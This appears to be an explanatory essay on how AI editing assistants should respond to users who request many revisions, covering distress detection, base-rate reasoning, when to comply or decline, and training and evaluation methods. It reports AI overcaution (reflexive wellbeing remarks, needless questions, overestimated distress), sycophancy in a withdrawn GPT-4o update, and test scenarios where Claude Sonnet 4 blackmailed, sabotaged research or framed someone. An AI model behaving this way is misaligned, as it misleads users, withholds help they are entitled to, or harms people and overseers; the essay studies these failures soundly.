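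Neither company promises that its models will behave this way. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Developers can't use the rules to train or test a model on version C if the rules don't settle what the model should do. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. An example in which an anxious applicant with a five o'clock deadline asks a question the model has already answered six times would have been more instructive.

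## Choosing between complying, commenting and declining

Anthropic and OpenAI give their models considerable discretion over whether to comment when an applicant keeps asking for revisions. An assistant has to decide from the text of the conversation, and almost every sign of trouble there also has an innocent explanation.

### Signs in the conversation

An assistant can infer little about a user from one vague request such as "make it better". The user may be writing in a second language and unable to name the fault, or typing one-handed on a phone. But if the user makes several vague requests in a row, the assistant lacks information it needs, which is a good reason to ask a question.

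When someone returns to an earlier draft, that is better evidence about the drafts than about the person. An anxious person might go back because every change feels risky, but a sensible editor would also go back after trying a dozen alternatives and liking none of them. Either way, the fourth draft in version B is probably the best so far.

Ever smaller changes are also weak evidence of whether the user is nearly finished or stuck. Proofreading normally moves from paragraphs to commas, and GPT-5.5's edits to conference abstracts shrank within a few rounds with no user involved. According to guidance from the University of Iowa (2026), many people reach a point where they stop improving a draft and start weighing versions that are all more or less fine. Often they are no longer sure what they are trying to improve.

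The assistant should give more weight to a question it has already answered. Wang's bachelor's thesis, *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction* (2026), sets out rules for recognising reassurance seeking in Reddit posts. A post had to concern a perceived threat and also contain a demand for certainty, a doubt that had survived earlier reassurance, a request to confirm a judgment, or escalating fears. Wang excluded people who wanted new information, were only venting, or were openly weighing a decision.

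When a user repeats a question about a letter, the innocent explanation is that the text has changed. An applicant who asks whether the twelfth draft sounds arrogant may have had an answer only about the eleventh. The assistant should therefore check whether the relevant sentence has changed since it last answered. Its earlier answer may also have been too vague to resolve the question.

Even wording that strongly suggests reassurance seeking can mislead. Wang searched forums where reassurance seeking was likely for phrases such as "please reassure me" and "am I overthinking", and found about 1,900 posts, but only about half (959) met the definition.

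A user saying they are upset is the most direct sign, but people also say things like "this letter is killing me" when they aren't upset. Someone who is upset may be upset about losing their last job, and revising the letter may be a welcome distraction.

A passed deadline matters most for the outcome, but it is the weakest evidence about the applicant. The applicant may have sent an earlier draft at half past four and now be adapting the letter for another charity, or the charity may have extended the deadline. The assistant usually can't tell what time it is, so it helps to ask whether the applicant has sent the letter.

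### How well models recognise distress

Models can apply a clear definition to explicit posts quite well. Three people labelled 100 of Wang's posts, and GPT-5.4's agreement with each of them ranged from 0.78 to 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The people agreed with one another about as well. But many of these posts, especially those about health, expressed fear openly. Posts about relationships and decisions often mixed a plea for reassurance with a practical question, and GPT-5.4 was less confident about those. A revision request such as "Could you soften the second paragraph?" gives a model much less information than any of these posts.

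Mild cases are harder to judge. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) had 321 people rate the distress in 1,198 posts from six Reddit communities, including forums for fathers and veterans. Some raters belonged to the group in question and knew where the post came from, while others were outsiders who did not. The researchers then had language models rate the posts. When insiders saw mild distress or none, models with publicly available weights agreed with them only 31% to 44% of the time, mostly because the models rated the distress higher. The outsiders were much more balanced, rating 18% of all posts too high and 19% too low.

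Among the commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also overestimated distress in the milder posts, but Claude Opus 4 rated 10% of all posts too high and 34% too low. All these models are from 2025 or earlier. The researchers had selected most of the posts for emotional content, which probably inflated the errors, but on a smaller random sample the models with public weights still overestimated distress more often than they underestimated it.

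Aquilina and colleagues also examined the reasons two of the models gave. The models often focused on an emotional phrase and ignored the story around it. Telling models which community a post came from made them overestimate distress less but miss more real distress. An instruction to "remember that people exaggerate" could easily have the same effect on an editing assistant.

People don't always agree about what a message calls for. For *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (Randhawa, Raza and colleagues, 2026), two trained annotators read 1,296 questions that patients had sent to doctors. They disagreed in 24% of cases on whether the doctor should respond with warmth or concern, and in 31% on whether the doctor should acknowledge the patient's feelings or experiences. A model trained on one annotator's answers would look mistaken to the other in many of these cases.

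Reading too much distress into a message can also make the help worse. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, fed Reddit posts to two small models a fragment at a time. They applied a simple classifier to each model's internal activity to estimate how distressed the model took the writer to be. As that estimate rose, both models offered fewer facts, skills and explanations. This is only a correlation, in models far weaker than current ones. If it holds for editing, an assistant that wrongly takes an applicant to be upset may offer sympathy when the applicant needed to be told that the second paragraph repeats the third.

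Most published work by AI companies concerns situations much more serious than repeated revision requests. OpenAI has developed summaries that help ChatGPT recognise risks spread across ordinary messages, but so far they cover only self-harm and harm to others. No published study appears to have tested whether a model can tell an anxious reviser from a careful one.

### What a sign is worth

Even a good sign can be wrong most of the time if the condition is rare. Suppose that 5% of users who send twenty revision requests do so mainly out of anxiety. Suppose also that 80% of these users repeat a question that the assistant has answered, and that 20% of the others do. All three numbers are invented. Among 1,000 such users, the result would be:

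| | Repeat an answered question | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not anxious | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 users who show the sign, about 17%, are anxious. If the assistant told all 230 that they seemed anxious, it would be wrong about 190 of them. These would be false alarms, meaning comments or refusals that the situation did not warrant. The assistant would also miss the ten anxious users who don't show the sign, because it would say nothing to them.

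The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the sign = odds before × (share of anxious users with the sign ÷ share of others with it).

Before the sign appears, the odds that a user is anxious are 5 to 95. The sign is four times as common among anxious users as among others (80% ÷ 20%), so the odds become 20 to 95, which is again a probability of 17%.

An explicit statement changes the result a great deal. Suppose 30% of the anxious users write something like "I'm too anxious to send this", and only 0.5% of the others do, perhaps as a joke. That makes 15 anxious users and about five others, so roughly three in four people who write this are anxious. An assistant that waits for such a statement will rarely mistake other users for anxious ones, but it will miss 35 of the 50 anxious users.

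Nobody knows the true starting figure, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of these users who are anxious (invented) | After a repeated question | After an explicit statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 38% |
| 5% | 17% | 76% |
| 20% | 50% | 94% |

Real figures for severe problems are far lower. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a sign as accurate as the repeated question would be right about once in 170 cases. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because it could not otherwise detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations. An editing assistant has less reason to accept false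 alarms, because missing an anxious letter writer is far less serious than missing someone at risk of suicide.

Signs in a chat are seldom independent. Vague requests, for example, give the model nothing new to work with, so its changes get smaller. Counting both the vague requests and the smaller changes would mean counting much the same thing twice. Two signs as informative as the repeated question would raise the probability from 17% to 46% only if they were independent.

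To decide whether a remark about someone's anxiety is worth the risk, let a be the chance that they are anxious, B the benefit of a correct remark and H the harm of a wrong one. The remark is worth making when

a × B > (1 − a) × H.

If 17% of remarks are correct, a correct remark would have to do nearly five times as much good as a wrong one does harm. There is little reason to expect that, because nobody has shown that even correct remarks help.

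Tests of chatbots can hide this problem. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes a simulated user who has clear signs of OCD but describes their rituals as "just being careful", and a chatbot does badly if it accepts that description. That standard is reasonable when the testers have designed the user to have OCD, but most applicants who call themselves careful are telling the truth.

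### Comments about the text, the process and the person

An assistant can avoid much of the uncertainty by choosing a comment that doesn't depend on the user's state of mind.

| Subject of the comment | Example | What the assistant has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "The last three versions differ only in punctuation." | What the three versions say |
| Process | "Which matters more, warmth or brevity?" | That the letter can't easily have more of both |
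| Person | "You seem anxious." | How the user feels, and that they would want to hear it |

The safest comment is one about the text, because both the assistant and the applicant can check it. If the assistant wrongly says that three versions differ only in punctuation, the applicant can point to the new sentence in one of them. Whether the comment is true doesn't depend on whether the user is calm or frightened, so the 5% in the example doesn't matter.

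Asking the user to choose between warmth and brevity is pointless if cutting one dull sentence would achieve both. The University of Iowa suggests that people ask themselves what they are stuck on and whether they have to decide or verify it themselves. An assistant can adapt this by asking, "Is there something you need to decide that another draft won't resolve?" It can also suggest a limit for the user to accept or ignore, such as two more drafts and then a choice between them.

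Observations about the process need more care. "You've gone back to the fourth draft twice" is easy to verify, but some people will hear it as a complaint. The assistant should make such a remark only to explain what it is about to do, such as starting again from the fourth draft.

Comments about the user can be unwelcome even when they are meant kindly. When someone asked GPT-5.2 Instant why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, it began by telling them they were "not broken". OpenAI conceded in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the older model could make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions", and said the new one would use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, some users felt "infantilized" because ChatGPT assumed they were panicking when they only wanted information, and some cancelled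 their subscriptions.

Sympathy can also look like a substitute for doing the work. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), one participant described feeling manipulated when a chatbot acknowledged their frustration without addressing the problem behind it. An applicant who writes "still not right" for the sixth time may well be frustrated with the assistant's drafts.

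Telling an applicant "you seem anxious" in the middle of an edit may be unwelcome even if it is accurate. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 conclusions that a model had drawn from their own chats. The participants were more often curious than distressed. They became uncomfortable mainly when a conclusion misrepresented them or when they did not expect the system to use it. But they had volunteered to look at these conclusions, which the applicant has not done.

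Older research on feedback between people also supports keeping to the task. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results and found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse. Feedback tended to be less effective the more it drew people's attention towards themselves and away from the task. The studies measured performance and did not involve AI assistants, so they are only indirect evidence about an anxious applicant.

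Some models already comment on reassurance seeking. Wang turned 360 of the Reddit posts into messages to four models, and GPT-5.4 judged the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the pattern in 38% of its replies, and the other three did so in 19% to 23%. In one reply, Claude told someone who was ending a ten-year relationship that their "need for external validation" might be part of what they had to work on. That person had asked outright for confirmation that leaving was not a mistake, but the same remark would be bizarre in a reply to someone who wanted a shorter cover letter.

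Naming the pattern does not necessarily stop it. In 91% of its replies, GPT-5.4 prolonged the exchange in a way that could encourage reassurance seeking, for example by offering further analysis. Claude did so in 69%. The other two models rarely did this, but they almost always expressed more certainty than the facts supported. The exact percentages are uncertain because GPT-5.4 judged all the replies, including its own.

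### When to comply and when to comment

Recognising a problem is also easier than responding to it well. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on conversations about crises. In 35% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step that clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. Similarly, an editing assistant needs to know how to respond when it notices a sign of a problem.

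The assistant should comply by default, however many revisions the applicant has requested. The applicant doesn't have to justify wanting another draft. The assistant should say what it changed without overstating the improvement, and it can stop there if it has nothing else useful to say.

The assistant should add a comment when it notices something that affects a goal the user has mentioned and that it hasn't already pointed out. Examples include a fact about the night shelter that a revision dropped, or a deadline, which isn't strictly part of the text but is just as easy to verify. The number of previous drafts isn't a reason to comment, because the user can't act on it.

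Asking a question about the process makes sense when the next draft depends on a choice only the user can make, or when several vague requests have produced nothing the user kept. The assistant should normally ask one question and send a draft with it.

The assistant should comment on the person only after they bring up their own feelings. It should then offer support in response to what they said instead of inspecting the letter again. Even then, it has no basis for saying that the applicant has OCD or that anxiety explains the previous nineteen requests. But if a message suggests that someone may be in danger, the assistant should respond to that at once.

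### When the user brushes a comment aside

Suppose the assistant mentions the five o'clock deadline and the applicant replies, "I know, just fix the last line." The assistant should fix the line and drop the subject, because the applicant has heard the comment and made a decision. It shouldn't sulk, shorten its replies or make the same point in gentler words.

Silence is harder to interpret, because the applicant may have copied the new draft without reading the comment. If the comment was important and is still true, the assistant can repeat it once, in a few words at the top of its next reply. After that, it should raise the matter again only if something has changed, for instance if the applicant mentions that the application form takes twenty minutes to complete. If the applicant later asks whether the letter is ready, the assistant should give the same honest answer as before.

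Nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be, even when a life may be at stake. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 conversations in which a scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion to seek outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot made the suggestion at least once. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals. Nepal and colleagues find it hard to justify giving up after one refusal in that situation, but they also found that repetition alone was not enough. Only 2% of the replies that urged the user to seek help asked what was stopping them.

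A cover letter doesn't require that kind of persistence, but asking what is keeping the applicant from sending it may still be more useful than repeating a reminder. "Is there anything you need before you can send it?" might reveal that the applicant is waiting for a referee's phone number and has been requesting revisions just to pass the time.

### When to decline

An assistant should decline a harmless revision only in a few narrow situations, and there is a reasonable case against declining in each of them.

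One reason to decline is that the user has asked the assistant to stop them. An applicant might write at the start, "Don't let me change this after the tenth draft." At the eleventh request, the assistant can reply, "You asked me to stop you at ten drafts, so I've left the letter as it was. I'll change it if something new has come up."

The objection is that the applicant asking for an eleventh draft also set the limit and may now know better, perhaps because the charity has changed its name. The assistant can't reliably tell a good reason from an excuse, so it should accept any reason the applicant gives, or a plain statement that they have changed their mind. This makes the limit easy to escape, but it still gives the applicant a moment to think, which is probably all they can expect from a program they can close at any time.

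The assistant can also decline a change that would introduce an error. Suppose the applicant said earlier that they volunteered for one year and now asks for "three years". The assistant can make the other changes, leave that figure alone and ask which is right. The applicant knows their own life, and the earlier message may have been wrong, so the assistant should use the new figure once they confirm it. It should keep declining only if the applicant makes clear that the claim is false.

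The choice is hardest when the user has disclosed that the requests are a compulsion. Sheppard Pratt, an American psychiatric hospital, suggests that people with OCD give chatbots a standing instruction. ChatGPT proposed the wording, which begins, "I have OCD. Please do not give reassurance". Under the clinical audit framework, a chatbot should similarly practise "gently limiting reassurance" when a simulated user with OCD keeps asking whether something bad will happen.

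If a user with OCD has asked the assistant not to keep checking the same line, it can decline to check that line for the seventh time. It might write, "This is the line you asked me not to keep checking, so I'll leave it. If there's a fact to correct, I can do that now." It should still help with other edits, such as correcting dates or meeting a word limit, as it would for anyone.

Even this narrow refusal may be a mistake. Clinicians in a discussion group run by the Anxiety and Depression Association of America pointed out that the same exchange with a chatbot can be harmless for one person and risky for another, and that chatbots don't understand the condition a user may have. The assistant doesn't know whether the applicant has a therapist, what they have agreed with that therapist, or whether the afternoon of a deadline is a sensible time to practise. The applicant may feel abandoned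 and ask another chatbot that doesn't know about the OCD. So if the applicant has mentioned a compulsion but hasn't asked for limits, the assistant should ask, "Would you rather I didn't answer that one again?" and respect the reply.

### The three cover letters

In version A, the applicant has just learned that the charity changed its name. The assistant should comply and report what it did: "I've updated the name in both places. Nothing else has changed." The nineteen earlier requests are irrelevant, and a remark about them would only make the applicant wonder whether they had done something wrong.

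In version B, the applicant has asked for the fourth draft again and then written "make it better" for the twentieth time. The assistant has no new information except that the applicant went back to the fourth draft, which is a good clue about what they like. It could reply, "I've gone back to the fourth draft, since you keep choosing it, and cut a repeated phrase in the second paragraph. What would it need before you'd send it?"

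If the applicant ignores the question and writes "make it better" again, the assistant can make one more small change and describe it accurately, without asking again.

In version C, the deadline comes first because it matters most. The assistant could write, "You mentioned that applications close at five. I've softened the line about your last job as you asked, though I didn't find the old wording disloyal. This draft no longer says that you ran the night shelter's rota for a year, and I'd put that back." Everything in this reply comes from the conversation or is an honest opinion about the text. The reply doesn't mention anxiety or promise that nobody will ever take offence.

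If the applicant then writes "I'm scared of sending it", they have raised the subject themselves, so the assistant might answer, "Applying for a job you really want is nerve-racking, and you can send this while you're still nervous. Do you want to go through the application form together?"

### A novelist, a student and a business tool

Suppose a novelist with no deadline asks for a twentieth version of an opening paragraph. Trying out versions may be how they work, so the assistant should keep writing them and point out any effects on the rest of the book: "In this one the lighthouse is dark, but in chapter three Anna finds her way home by its lamp." Such a comment is more useful than one about how long the paragraph is taking. If the novelist then says they have spent a month on it and written nothing else, the assistant can suggest leaving it for now and trying the next scene.

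A student revising an essay asks the assistant to shorten the introduction and "add a strong quote" from an article they haven't supplied. The assistant should decline to invent a quote, because that would introduce an error, but it can still do the rest: "I've shortened the introduction. I don't have the article, but if you paste in the passage you want, I'll fit it in." The student should also decide what the essay argues. If they keep asking for a better argument, the assistant can ask which of two claims they actually believe, since it can't determine that by writing another draft.

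In the last case, the operator of a tool for writing customer notices has told the assistant to make no personal remarks. An employee asks for a twentieth version of a notice about refunds. The instruction rules out "you seem stressed", and the assistant should probably also avoid "you've asked for this several times". It can still comment on the text: "This matches version 17 except for the date. It gives customers 14 days to claim, but the policy you pasted in says 30." It can also ask who has to approve the notice, because the answer may show whose objections the next version has to address.

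If the employee writes that they are panicking because the notice goes out in ten minutes, the assistant can respond to the problem without discussing the panic. It can say, "Change 14 to 30 in the second line and it will match the policy," which is probably the most helpful reply with or without the operator's instruction.

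## Training a model to make this judgment

When an applicant has already had nineteen revisions, "this is ready" can be the best reply and still score badly in training. Preference training moves a model towards the replies that raters prefer, and raters usually compare two replies to a single message. They may prefer a fresh draft because "this is ready" can look like an excuse for not doing the work. If the extra draft does harm, perhaps because the applicant misses a deadline, that happens many messages later and never affects the score.

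*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding a model for each reply separately makes it passive. The model has little incentive to ask what the user wants, because a question doesn't immediately give the user a result. High scores for single replies also don't guarantee a good result overall, since an assistant might write a good introduction and a good conclusion that don't belong in the same article.

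### Two replies, scored twice

Suppose the applicant in version C asks, "Is it all right now, or should it be softer?" The assistant could send a new draft with the note "This version is warmer and should suit any reader." Or it could answer plainly, "It's ready. I don't find anything disloyal in it, and you mentioned that applications close at five."

A rater who sees only this exchange gives the new draft 8 out of 10 and the plain answer 6. The developer then continues the conversation ten times from each reply, with a simulated user playing the applicant. A conversation earns 10 points if the applicant applies in time and loses half a point for each further draft they read.

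| | New draft | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's score for the reply alone | 8 | 6 |
| Conversations in which the applicant applies in time | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Further drafts per conversation, on average | 6 | 2 |
| Average score for the whole conversation | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are invented, and the ranking depends on how the simulated applicants behave. If most of them took the plain answer as a brush-off and opened another chat, the new draft might rank first instead.

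Adding up the scores for single replies would not solve the problem. Six more drafts at 8 points each would add 48 points, so the model would seem to do better the longer the applicant stayed stuck.

### What went wrong with GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Of these failures, validating doubts matters most in version C, where the applicant already suspects that harmless sentences are rude.

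OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good replies written by people or other models. The model then writes its own replies, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data.

Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company still considers the thumbs useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people use them to rate a single reply, so the applicant in version C might well approve of every softened sentence and still regret the afternoon of revisions.

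The update did well on OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

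OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user tests look good, and said it would test for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The explanation is plausible, and it fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which people preferred sycophantic replies. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

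### Rewards for the whole conversation

CollabLLM replaces the score for a single reply with an estimate of where that reply leads:

value of a reply = average of R(whole conversation, g) over simulated continuations,

where g is the user's goal and R scores the conversation. R rises with success at the task and with how engaging a judge model finds the conversation, and it falls with the amount of text the user has to read and write.

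Wu and colleagues have the model write several candidate replies, and a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns after each one. They then rank the replies by estimated value and train the model towards the better ones. In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also removes common words, which the user never asked for, and another asks how the program should work. The code scored higher for immediate helpfulness, but the question scored much higher over the whole conversation because the user's answer led to a correct program.

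The method also helped with writing. A version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, worked with simulated users who each had an existing article in mind. After training, the similarity between its documents and those articles rose from 32.2 to 36.8 out of 100, and the model used about a fifth less text per conversation.

Wu and colleagues then asked 201 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. People were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original model and finished 10.4% sooner. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The original model's ratings fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while CollabLLM's rose, so a study that ended after three turns would have missed part of the difference.

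The method has some gaps when applied to a twentieth revision request. The simulations covered at most three turns ahead, and the harm in version C may be ten drafts away. The penalty for length also has a ceiling, so once a conversation reaches it, another ten drafts add no further penalty. Raising the ceiling is easy, but defining success is harder, because the simulated users had a finished article to compare with and a real applicant has no ideal cover letter. A developer could use cruder measures, such as whether the applicant sent the letter and whether it kept all the facts they had supplied.

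### Principles and the reasons for them

Developers can also write principles for how the assistant should behave and have a model correct its own training examples to follow them. Suppose the model drafts the reply "Here's a much stronger version," and one principle is not to claim an improvement it can't point to. The model compares the two versions of the letter, criticises its reply and rewrites it as "This version is shorter, but it no longer mentions the rota." The developer then trains the model on the rewritten reply.

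Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used this approach on a much more serious problem. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average, by resorting to blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the replies in the examples also explained the values behind the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

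A different set of examples worked just as well with about a tenth as much text. In each one, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude wrote a reply giving advice, then revised it while referring to the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on it.

A model trained on examples without reasons has to guess the rule. From fifty conversations in which the assistant returns the twentieth draft unchanged, the model could learn to stop when the text is finished or to stop at the twentieth request. A proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog addresses this by adding an earlier training stage, in which the model reads many documents that discuss the principles and the reasons for them. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that explained values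 carried over to new situations better than bare rules, and that concrete guidance worked better than vague appeals to behave ethically. The researchers studied only one kind of misbehaviour and did not test whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

OpenAI seems to be moving in a similar direction. When it updated its Model Spec in October 2026, it said it was exploring new training methods to help models internalise the principles, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The new Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which fairly describes what the thumbs ratings rewarded. But OpenAI has not yet shown that the new methods work, and Kutasov and colleagues tested blackmail and sabotage, which are very different from telling someone that the fourth draft was better.

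### Examples in which nothing should change

A model also needs examples in which the right response to a revision request is to leave the text alone. Gloaguen and colleagues blamed coding agents' needless edits on training tasks in which something nearly always needed fixing, and editing assistants may have learned from similar tasks.

Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, and some of the missing examples may be among them. Once an editor confirmed that these rewrites were worse, a developer could use them to teach the model to keep the original and explain why.

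The examples should come in matched pairs. In one conversation, the twentieth draft is correct and the assistant says so. The other conversation is identical except that the draft gives the wrong closing date for a job, and the assistant fixes it. A model can't get both right by counting requests. Training only on correct drafts would probably make the model miss real faults, as the coding agents did more often when the researchers let them leave the code unchanged.

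No published study seems to have trained a model on such pairs for ordinary prose, so this remains a proposal.

### A second model that checks each reply

A developer can have another model check the assistant's replies before users see them, instead of changing the assistant itself. *PAIR-SAFE* (Kim, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this for mental health support. One model writes a reply, and a judge model compares it with a clinical checklist for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. The judge either lets the reply go out unchanged or sends it back with feedback.

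The judge with the clinical checklist sent back 32.67% of replies, while a judge with general instructions about safety, helpfulness and empathy sent back only 0.39%. An editing assistant would similarly need a judge with specific questions, such as whether the assistant calls a change an improvement without saying what improved, whether a fact has disappeared from the letter, and whether the assistant has already made the same comment.

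The clinical judge also scored the final conversations, and its scores could have favoured replies written to satisfy it, so independent ratings are more convincing. Sixty mental health professionals rated the revised replies higher than the originals for safety (by 0.71 standard deviations), empathy (0.48) and four other qualities. But a clinician on the research team compared 48 pairs closely and judged 30 revisions better, eight much the same and ten worse. Some of the worse ones had replaced an open question with a supportive statement. In version B, such a judge might delete the question "What would it need before you'd send it?" and leave only encouragement.

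Each round of checking and revision brought a smaller gain than the last. The share of conversations that met a quality threshold rose from 69% to 77% after the first round and to 84% after the second, but only from 87% to 88% in the fourth. So it makes sense to limit the judge to one or two rounds.

The judge in *PAIR-SAFE* received only the four most recent turns. That would be too few here, because the evidence in version B includes a draft from sixteen requests ago. The judge would need the whole conversation, which would make each check slower and more expensive.

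### Recent progress on sycophancy

Automated research has made training methods faster to develop. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. For each kind, five agents proposed training methods, tested them in runs of about half an hour, and read one another's results.

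In 98% of their attempts to reduce sycophancy, the agents trained the model on its own answers from cases where it had not given in to the user. This approach didn't require a stronger model to imitate. The best method also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, in which users kept disputing the truth.

In two comparison runs with the full system, the best methods closed only about 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The study also defined sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief. The applicant never stated one, so an assistant could call every new draft "much stronger" and still pass that test. Chen and colleagues' simulated conversations lasted at most five turns, and in *SPINE* many models resisted for that long but gave in later.

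The training may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores on a test of precise instructions, such as length limits, fell for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Each drop was small enough to be due to chance, but a drop in all ten suggests a real effect. An applicant with a 300-word limit might prefer an assistant that is slightly sycophantic but keeps to the limit.

Training could also make a model too resistant to correction. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the user pressures it, can reinforce the model's existing faults. If an assistant wrongly judges that a letter is ready, such training could teach it to keep saying so even after the applicant has explained what is missing.

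In an early test on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on a test covering all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that a few thousand good examples can teach a model a lot. But the agents had a score to improve, and they would also need one to train a model to handle the twentieth revision request.

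### When concern becomes a reflex

Training against sycophancy can also teach a model to express concern when none is needed. Claude's habit of telling users to go to bed is an example of this, whatever caused it. If most long conversations in the training data end with a comment on the user's wellbeing, a model may learn to make such comments whenever a conversation is long. It would then comment on the wellbeing of the applicant in version A when they ask to correct the charity's name.

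CollabLLM provides some direct evidence of this kind of excess. After training the model on programming tasks, the researchers tested it on clear and ambiguous questions about short texts. It asked for clarification of 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But it also answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

If an editing assistant had the same rates and 100 of every 1,000 requests were ambiguous, the training would produce about 37 more useful questions and 163 more needless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much needless questions annoy people. A participant in the writing study complained that CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given.

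Prompting a model to ask questions may be even clumsier than training it to. Wu and colleagues also tested the original model with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions, and people took longer with that version than with CollabLLM. One participant said the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over".

To prevent such reflexes, developers can train the model on many long conversations in which the best response is just the revision. They can also penalize repeating a comment the user has already dismissed, and vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the number of drafts. Chen and colleagues similarly rejected any training method that made the larger models refuse more harmless requests. Developers of an editing assistant need to reject methods that make it add more unnecessary comments.

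Askell and colleagues hope that Claude will understand its situation well enough to construct any rule they might have written for it. An assistant with that understanding would know why it mentions a deadline, so it would see no point in mentioning it to someone who has just said they've applied. Training on comments alone doesn't guarantee that a model has learned this.

### Who should supply the labels

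All of these methods need someone to decide which response was right. Users know best what they wanted and whether they got it, but they often judge too early. A developer could ask a sample of users the next day whether they sent the letter and whether they wish the assistant had said anything sooner, instead of asking for a thumbs-up on each draft. Their answers would cover the whole afternoon of revisions, though the people who answer may differ from those who don't, and someone who missed the deadline may blame the assistant.

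Editors are better judges of the text. They can compare the fourth and twentieth drafts without knowing which is which, and check whether a claim like "shorter and clearer" is true. They will often disagree about style, as the readers in Rashkin and colleagues' study did, and a developer should keep that disagreement in the data. If three editors prefer one draft and three prefer the other, the assistant should learn to call the choice a matter of taste.

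Clinicians should label the few conversations in which a user has disclosed a compulsion or serious distress, because they know that repeated reassurance can be part of a disorder, and a user or an editor may not. They would be a poor choice for ordinary revision requests. Because they work with patients, they may see symptoms where an editor would see a fussy client, and a model trained on their labels could do the same. *PAIR-SAFE* also gives a reason to have clinicians compare replies side by side, since its average ratings hid the ten revisions that had made a reply worse.

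Models can label far more conversations than people can, but they may be least reliable in unusual situations. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected training examples with Anthropic's preference model, which stands in for human raters, than when they had another model check for bad behaviour. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for the kind of situation in those examples. A twentieth revision request may be just as unusual for a preference model trained on short exchanges.

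The user's and editors' labels will sometimes conflict. For example, a user may be glad to have had thirty drafts of a letter that every editor considers finished at the fourth. The user's label should then determine whether the assistant was right to keep revising, and the editors' labels what it may say about the result, so that it learns to supply the thirtieth draft without calling it the best.

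## Testing whether a model makes it well

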